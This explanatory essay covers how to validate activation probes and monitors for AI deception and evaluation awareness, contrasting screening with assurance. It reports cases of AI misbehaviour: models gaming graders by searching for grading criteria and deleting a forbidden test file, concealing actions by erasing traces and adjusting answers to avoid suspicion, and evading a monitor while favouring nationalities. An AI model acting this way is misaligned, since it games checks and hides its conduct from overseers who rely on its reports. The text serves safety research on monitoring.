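How much evidence a probe reading needs depends on how it will be used. A probe that only flags texts for a reviewer can be useful even if most of its flags are wrong. But if a low score helps clear a model for release, the probe has to work in the cases nobody will check.

Doctors face the same problem with the blood test for prostate-specific antigen. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, describe the test's results as consistent and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because readings are often high when there is no cancer and treating the cancers it finds often doesn't help. It is still useful for following patients after treatment.

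### From activation to action

In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, Kane (1990) proposed starting validation from the intended use of a score. The researcher writes down each inference that leads from the score to a decision, then looks for evidence about the most doubtful ones. Kane warns that without such a list, researchers tend to collect whatever evidence is easiest to get. For probes, the easiest evidence is usually AUROC.

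Cook and Hatala describe the four inferences in Kane's later work. Scoring turns a performance into a number. Generalisation goes from that number to performance across the whole test domain. Extrapolation goes from test performance to real-life performance, and decision goes from real-life performance to an action.

Suppose a company pauses an AI agent whenever its deception probe scores above 3. Kane's inferences then fit into three steps:

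| Step | What the company assumes | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Activation to score (scoring) | The readout gives a repeatable number that suits the claim. | A layer, pooling rule and threshold fixed in advance, similar scores after retraining, and tests on texts of the same length as those in use |
| Score to concept (generalisation and extrapolation) | High scores mean deception, both in other test texts and in real use. | Held-out examples, edits that change only a nuisance, agreement with a different method, and labelled cases from real use |
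| Concept to action (decision) | Pausing the agent is better than letting it continue. | Error rates at the threshold, the frequency of deception, and the costs of false alarms and misses |

A weak inference can rule out one use of a measure without ruling out another. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) applied Kane's inferences to a scale of AI capability. The scoring inference failed because six of the nine testable anchors behaved differently depending on release year. Removing the suspect anchors left the models in the same order but changed the distances between them. The scale could therefore still support a ranking, but not the price index built on it, which depended on those distances.

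Broader claims also need stronger evidence, as *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) points out for machine-learning benchmarks. Evidence from one setting may not carry over to another. In an example from *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions*, evidence that supports using an exam to decide whether medical students pass a paediatrics course would not justify using the same exam to license doctors. Likewise, a company that validated a deception probe on role-play needs new evidence before using it on agents that write code.

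### A perfect AUROC that depended on one tag

A probe with a perfect AUROC may still not be detecting the concept it was trained to detect. One researcher trained a probe for monitoring awareness, meaning a model's belief that someone is watching it, and got an AUROC of 1.00. A tag identifying the user as a free-tier customer marked the prompts in the monitored condition. Deleting the tag lowered the AUROC to 0.50, while deleting a random span of the same length lowered it only to 0.88.

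The test doesn't fully establish the researcher's conclusion that the probe was detecting the tag and not the model's belief. If the tag was the model's only clue that someone was watching, deleting it would have removed the belief too, and even a perfect belief probe would have fallen to 0.50. The researcher could separate the two explanations with one test that announces the monitoring in different words and another that keeps the tag but adds a statement that nobody reads free-tier chats. A belief probe should respond to the reworded announcement in the first test but not to the tag in the second.

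Steering along the probe's direction changed the model's behaviour no more than steering along random directions, but the behaviour almost never occurred, so this result was inconclusive. The rarity also distorted a check on the two language models that judged the outputs. They agreed about 99% of the time, yet their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was zero. For example, if each judge flags one output in 200 and they pick different ones, they agree on 99% of outputs, but two judges flagging at random at that rate would agree about as often.

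The same set of checks gave a mostly positive result for a direction linked to refusal. Its AUROC was 0.97, compared with 0.59 for simple statistics of the text. Ablating it cut the refusal rate from 79% to 47%, while ablating a random direction changed the rate by two percentage points. The checks therefore do not reject every probe, and can identify a direction that affects the model's behaviour.

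### Screening for something rare

In screening, a reading triggers a review. Suppose a probe detects 90% of deceptive texts, gives false alarms on 1% of honest ones, and runs on a million texts, 100 of them deceptive. It catches 90 deceptive texts and raises 9,999 false alarms, so about 0.9% of the texts it flags are deceptive.

The company could require two readouts to sound before it calls a reviewer. If each readout detects 90% of deceptive texts independently of the other, the pair detects 81%. The benefit depends on whether the two readouts give false alarms on the same texts:

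| Alarm rule | Deceptive texts caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One readout | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Both readouts, with independent errors | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Both readouts, sharing half of their false alarms | 81 | 5,000 | 1.6% |

Adding more readouts that share those 5,000 false alarms would never remove them. The mean and the maximum of one probe's scores could easily share half their false alarms, since both rely on the same direction.

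The company can measure this overlap using only honest texts. On 10,000 of them, each readout should give about 100 false alarms. About one text will set off both readouts if the false alarms are independent, and about 50 will if half are shared.

A probe that is right in 0.9% of alarms can still be worth using. Reviewers would read about 10,000 texts instead of a million and find 90 of the 100 deceptive ones. Whether that is good enough depends on the cost of a review and the consequences of missing the other ten.

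### Why the absence of an alarm needs more evidence

Using a probe for assurance means treating the absence of a high reading as evidence of safety. Medical educators similarly distinguish low-stakes from high-stakes uses of a test. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool for robotic setup* concludes that the evidence for a test of surgical-robot skills supports using it to give trainees feedback, but not yet for accreditation.

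In the example above, only about 1 in 99,000 texts without an alarm is deceptive. This rate is low mostly because deception is rare. Even without a probe, only 1 in 10,000 texts would be deceptive.

The probe's contribution is easier to see when deception is less rare. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive in a safety test, and the probe raises no alarm. The odds of deception are then

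odds after the test = odds before the test × miss rate / (1 − false-alarm rate)

If a probe with a 10% miss rate and a 1% false-alarm rate raises no alarm, the probability of deception falls from 10% to 1.1%. If the probe misses 90% of this kind of deception, the developer still sees no alarm, but the probability falls only to 9.2%.

Running more tests may not help, because the probe can miss deception in every test for the same reason. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model is deceptive, and a 20% chance that the probe's direction doesn't respond at all to the kind of deception this model would use. If the developer ran unlimited tests and got no alarm, with a threshold that kept the overall chance of any false alarm at 1%, the probability of deception would still be at least about 2.2%.

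A developer can reduce misses by flagging a text when either of two readouts flags it. If each readout misses 10% of deceptive texts, the pair misses 1% when their misses are independent and 5% when they share half their misses. Unlike shared false alarms, shared misses can only be measured with deceptive examples.

In screening, reviewers also see every false alarm, but nobody normally reads the texts that raise no alarm, where the misses are. The company's reviewers would have to read an average of about 99,000 of these texts, chosen at random, to find one miss. A monitor that has stopped working also looks the same as one with nothing to report. Barez and colleagues warn of such silent failures when inputs change, and recommend tracking performance on live data. An operator could also slip known deceptive texts into the monitor's input and check that it still flags them.

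### The missing examples of deception

Estimating a miss rate requires examples that people can confidently label as deceptive. A researcher who wants to be 95% confident that a probe misses at most 10% of deceptive texts needs at least 29 independent examples with no misses, according to the formula Gao used for false alarms.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack labelled examples of strategic deception, the kind that worries them most. A model deceives strategically when it systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They identify three obstacles to labelling this kind of deception.

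Behaviour that looks deceptive may be a reflex. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarised loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor did not catch. It might have planned to hide its reasons, or it might only have learned a habit of criticising those applicants. A deception probe should give a high reading in the first case, but perhaps not in the second.

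The model may also be playing a part. Researchers often get deceptive replies by giving a model a fictional role, and it is unclear whether a model that plays a liar intends to mislead anyone. Finally, a prompt may change what the model believes. A model that contradicts what it said in another context may be lying, or it may be sincerely reporting a different belief.

Researchers can investigate these cases by changing what the model has reason to believe and checking whether its behaviour changes to match. This takes work for each example, so it is hard to build a large test set. Smith and colleagues also consider several shortcuts:

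- **Testing for falsehood instead of deception.** This avoids questions about intent, but the researcher still has to know what the model believes.
- **Labelling from the model's written reasoning.** They consider this sound for current models, but it may not remain so.
- **Training models to deceive.** It can be just as hard to establish what these models believe and want.
- **Collecting cases from real use.** These are more realistic than constructed tests, but someone still has to label them.
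- **Training on simple cases and hoping the probe generalises.** This may work, but confirming it requires the missing complex examples.

They consider these shortcuts useful but insufficient alone.

The objection matters more for assurance than for screening. A reviewer who finds that an agent secretly deleted a failing test can act on that finding without deciding whether the deletion was strategic or habitual. But a developer who claims that a model does not deceive strategically needs a miss rate for strategic deception specifically.

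### Internal readings in a system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company released only to selected organisations, reports both kinds of use. Its white-box methods, which examine a model's activations, include emotion vectors, sparse autoencoder features and an activation verbaliser. The verbaliser is a version of the model trained to describe a single token's activation in words, and Anthropic warns that it can invent details.

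Anthropic used sparse autoencoder features to screen transcripts during training. For each feature, such as one for "strategic manipulation", it took the maximum activation in a transcript and flagged the transcript if that maximum exceeded the 99th percentile of a calibration set. An automated system then grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded groups in which, for example, the model was only reading about the concept. People reviewed the most worrying groups. One flagged transcript showed the model searching the file system for its grading criteria.

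A maximum is sensible for screening because later stages can remove false alarms, but screening for many concepts produces more false alarms to remove. With 100 features, independent readings, and thresholds that each flag 1% of ordinary transcripts, 63% of ordinary transcripts would exceed at least one threshold. Maxima also rise with length, so the calibration set needs transcripts about as long as those being screened.

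The card's figures for evaluation awareness depend on whether the unit is a turn, a conversation or a full investigation. Judges who read the verbaliser's descriptions and the model's text found signs of awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns during safety tests. But 28.7% of separate conversations contained at least one turn with awareness that the model didn't express, as did most full investigations. These figures are compatible because a longer unit has more chances to include a positive turn. Anyone claiming that the model "rarely suspects a test" therefore needs to state the unit.

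As a control, Anthropic examined about 2,700 turns from ordinary coding sessions and found evaluation awareness in only seven. These sessions were real, but they also differed from the tests in topic and stakes, and Anthropic notes that high-stakes real use might produce more false signs of awareness. A difference-of-means probe was noisy and only weakly correlated with the judgements based on the verbaliser. Anthropic was more confident about transcripts that both methods flagged. That is a reasonable way to choose cases to study, but it doesn't show how often either method misses evaluation awareness.

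The card also describes a transcript on which two methods gave conflicting results. The model deleted a test file it had been forbidden to modify. The verbaliser's descriptions mentioned grading on about 10% of the tokens, but no sparse autoencoder feature for awareness of a grader was active. Anthropic trusted the verbaliser and suspected that the sparse autoencoder was too small to have learned the feature. But the prompt had mentioned a reward for passing tests, so the verbaliser might partly have been describing the prompt. Running the verbaliser on transcripts with the same prompt but no deletion would help show whether the signs of concern about grading were specific to the deletion.

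Anthropic also intervened on evaluation awareness, subtracting directions linked to it from the activations of an earlier version of the model. Misbehaviour increased modestly, mainly because the model cooperated more with misuse, but remained less frequent than in the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, without steering. The intervention provides better evidence for assurance than a low awareness score because it tests whether good behaviour depends on suspecting a test.

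### What do the emotion vectors measure?

Anthropic used emotion vectors, the kind of direction Hollowell studied, in two parts of the card, and the results seem to conflict. The model's "desperate" score rose when it repeatedly failed at a task, and in some cases such a rise came before the model cheated. But scores for positive emotions were higher, and scores for negative emotions lower, before destructive actions such as deleting files without permission than before comparable harmless choices. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more common.

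The Decoder reports that Anthropic has proposed monitoring emotion vectors for spikes in representations such as desperation, as an early warning of dangerous behaviour. The card's results suggest that an alarm on desperation alone could miss destructive actions. Smoothing could also hide short spikes. The card plots one transcript with a rolling mean of 500 tokens and another with 2,000. A 100-token spike would keep a fifth of its height in the first plot and a twentieth in the second.

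In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) offers two explanations for the card's results. The vectors may track emotion-like states that drive behaviour, or they may reflect the model's representation of its situation, such as having few options left, which people happen to describe in emotional language. Peiris favours the second because it explains both sets of results with one mechanism.

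One of Peiris's arguments against an emotional cause is weak, because a state could affect a model's choices without affecting its tone. Peiris cites an earlier study in which steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards desperation increased cheating without making its text sound desperate. The situational explanation can also fit almost any change in scores, since the change can be redescribed as a change of situation.

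Peiris proposes a more useful test, which is to check the emotion scores from two episodes in which earlier versions of the model hid what they had done. One wrote code that erased its own traces, and the other saw an answer by accident, then widened its confidence interval to avoid suspicion. Anthropic reported sparse autoencoder features and verbaliser descriptions for these episodes, but not emotion scores. If the emotion scores stayed flat while features for concealment were active, emotion monitoring would have missed both episodes, whichever explanation is right. Catching both wouldn't show that a probe is reliable, because its miss rate could still be as high as 78% at 95% confidence.

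The card also compares emotion scores with a language-model judge's ratings of the model's text. Across seven dimensions, the correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.46, so the two measures shared 3% to 21% of their variance. Some disagreements arose when the model described an emotion without expressing it. Anthropic cautions that the vectors respond to the emotions of any character in the text, not just the model's own persona. It doesn't treat the vectors as evidence for or against subjective experience.

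Even a valid reading may not show what the model will do next. Strongly amplifying a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made the model stop looking for credentials and refuse, although the feature had also been active during the search. A high score could therefore accompany either the dangerous action or a refusal. This ambiguity matters little if a high score prompts a review, but a system that automatically stopped the model might interrupt a refusal. Later assessments still draw on similar readings to support their conclusions. In the Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic writes that its interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware when its reckless actions are transgressive.

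### Are probes still cheap after validation?

Barez and colleagues describe a pragmatic approach to interpretability, which aims for methods that help with safety tasks even if they don't fully explain a model. Probes suit this approach because they add little computation and can help a company that doesn't know how a network represents deception. In the screening example, one probe cut the amount of text to read by 99% while keeping 90% of the deceptive texts.

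Supporters of a more ambitious approach reply that partial understanding can't rule out hidden failures. Barez and colleagues recommend the pragmatic approach for immediate safety measures and the ambitious one for guaranteeing that harmful behaviour is absent. This closely matches the difference between screening and assurance. But the ambitious approach can't yet provide such guarantees for large models. Even for small networks trained on a type of abstract algebra, later researchers twice found that a careful explanation was incomplete.

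The stronger reply to the pragmatic case is that although a probe takes little compute to run, most of the effort goes into validating it. A developer has to collect labelled examples, test for nuisance variables and measure error rates on realistic texts, then repeat much of this when the model or its use changes.

A pragmatist can answer that other monitors need validation too. Smith and colleagues note that the labelling problems they describe also affect methods that ask a model whether it lied. A fair comparison between a probe and a text-reading monitor should therefore include the work of validating both. Probes don't always add much. Barez and colleagues cite research in which tools that describe activations in words gave automated investigators no clear advantage over studying behaviour.

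The pragmatic case is convincing for screening because reviewing alarms also produces labels. These labels cover only cases the probe already catches, so reviewers still need to check some cases at random. For assurance against strategic deception, the objection about cost is currently stronger because more computation cannot replace the missing examples.

Until those examples exist, a developer can report a narrower result. Barez and colleagues recommend stating how much of a network an analysis covered, instead of claiming that the network contains no deception. A developer using a probe might similarly write, "No 16-token window in these 5,000 replies scored above the threshold. In testing, that threshold missed 12% of role-played lies."

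### Minimum evidence for common claims

This table is this reference's synthesis, not a published standard. Each row gives a minimum, and a decision with higher stakes would need more.

| Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| The concept can be decoded from this layer. | AUROC on held-out texts, with edited copies kept on the same side of the split and a comparison with a text-only classifier |
| This text deserves a review. | Detection and false-alarm rates at the chosen threshold on texts like those in use, and the expected number of alarms |
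| This text contains the concept. | All of the above, plus tests for likely nuisances and agreement with a method that doesn't share the probe's labels or direction |
| One group or model has more of the concept than another. | Evidence that the score has the same intercept and loading in both, for example from anchor texts |
| The network uses this direction. | Steering or ablation that changes the relevant behaviour more than matched control directions do |
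| The concept is absent, so the model is safe in this respect. | An upper limit on the miss rate for confidently labelled cases of the kind that matters, a stated scope, regular checks that the monitor still works, and separate behavioural evidence |
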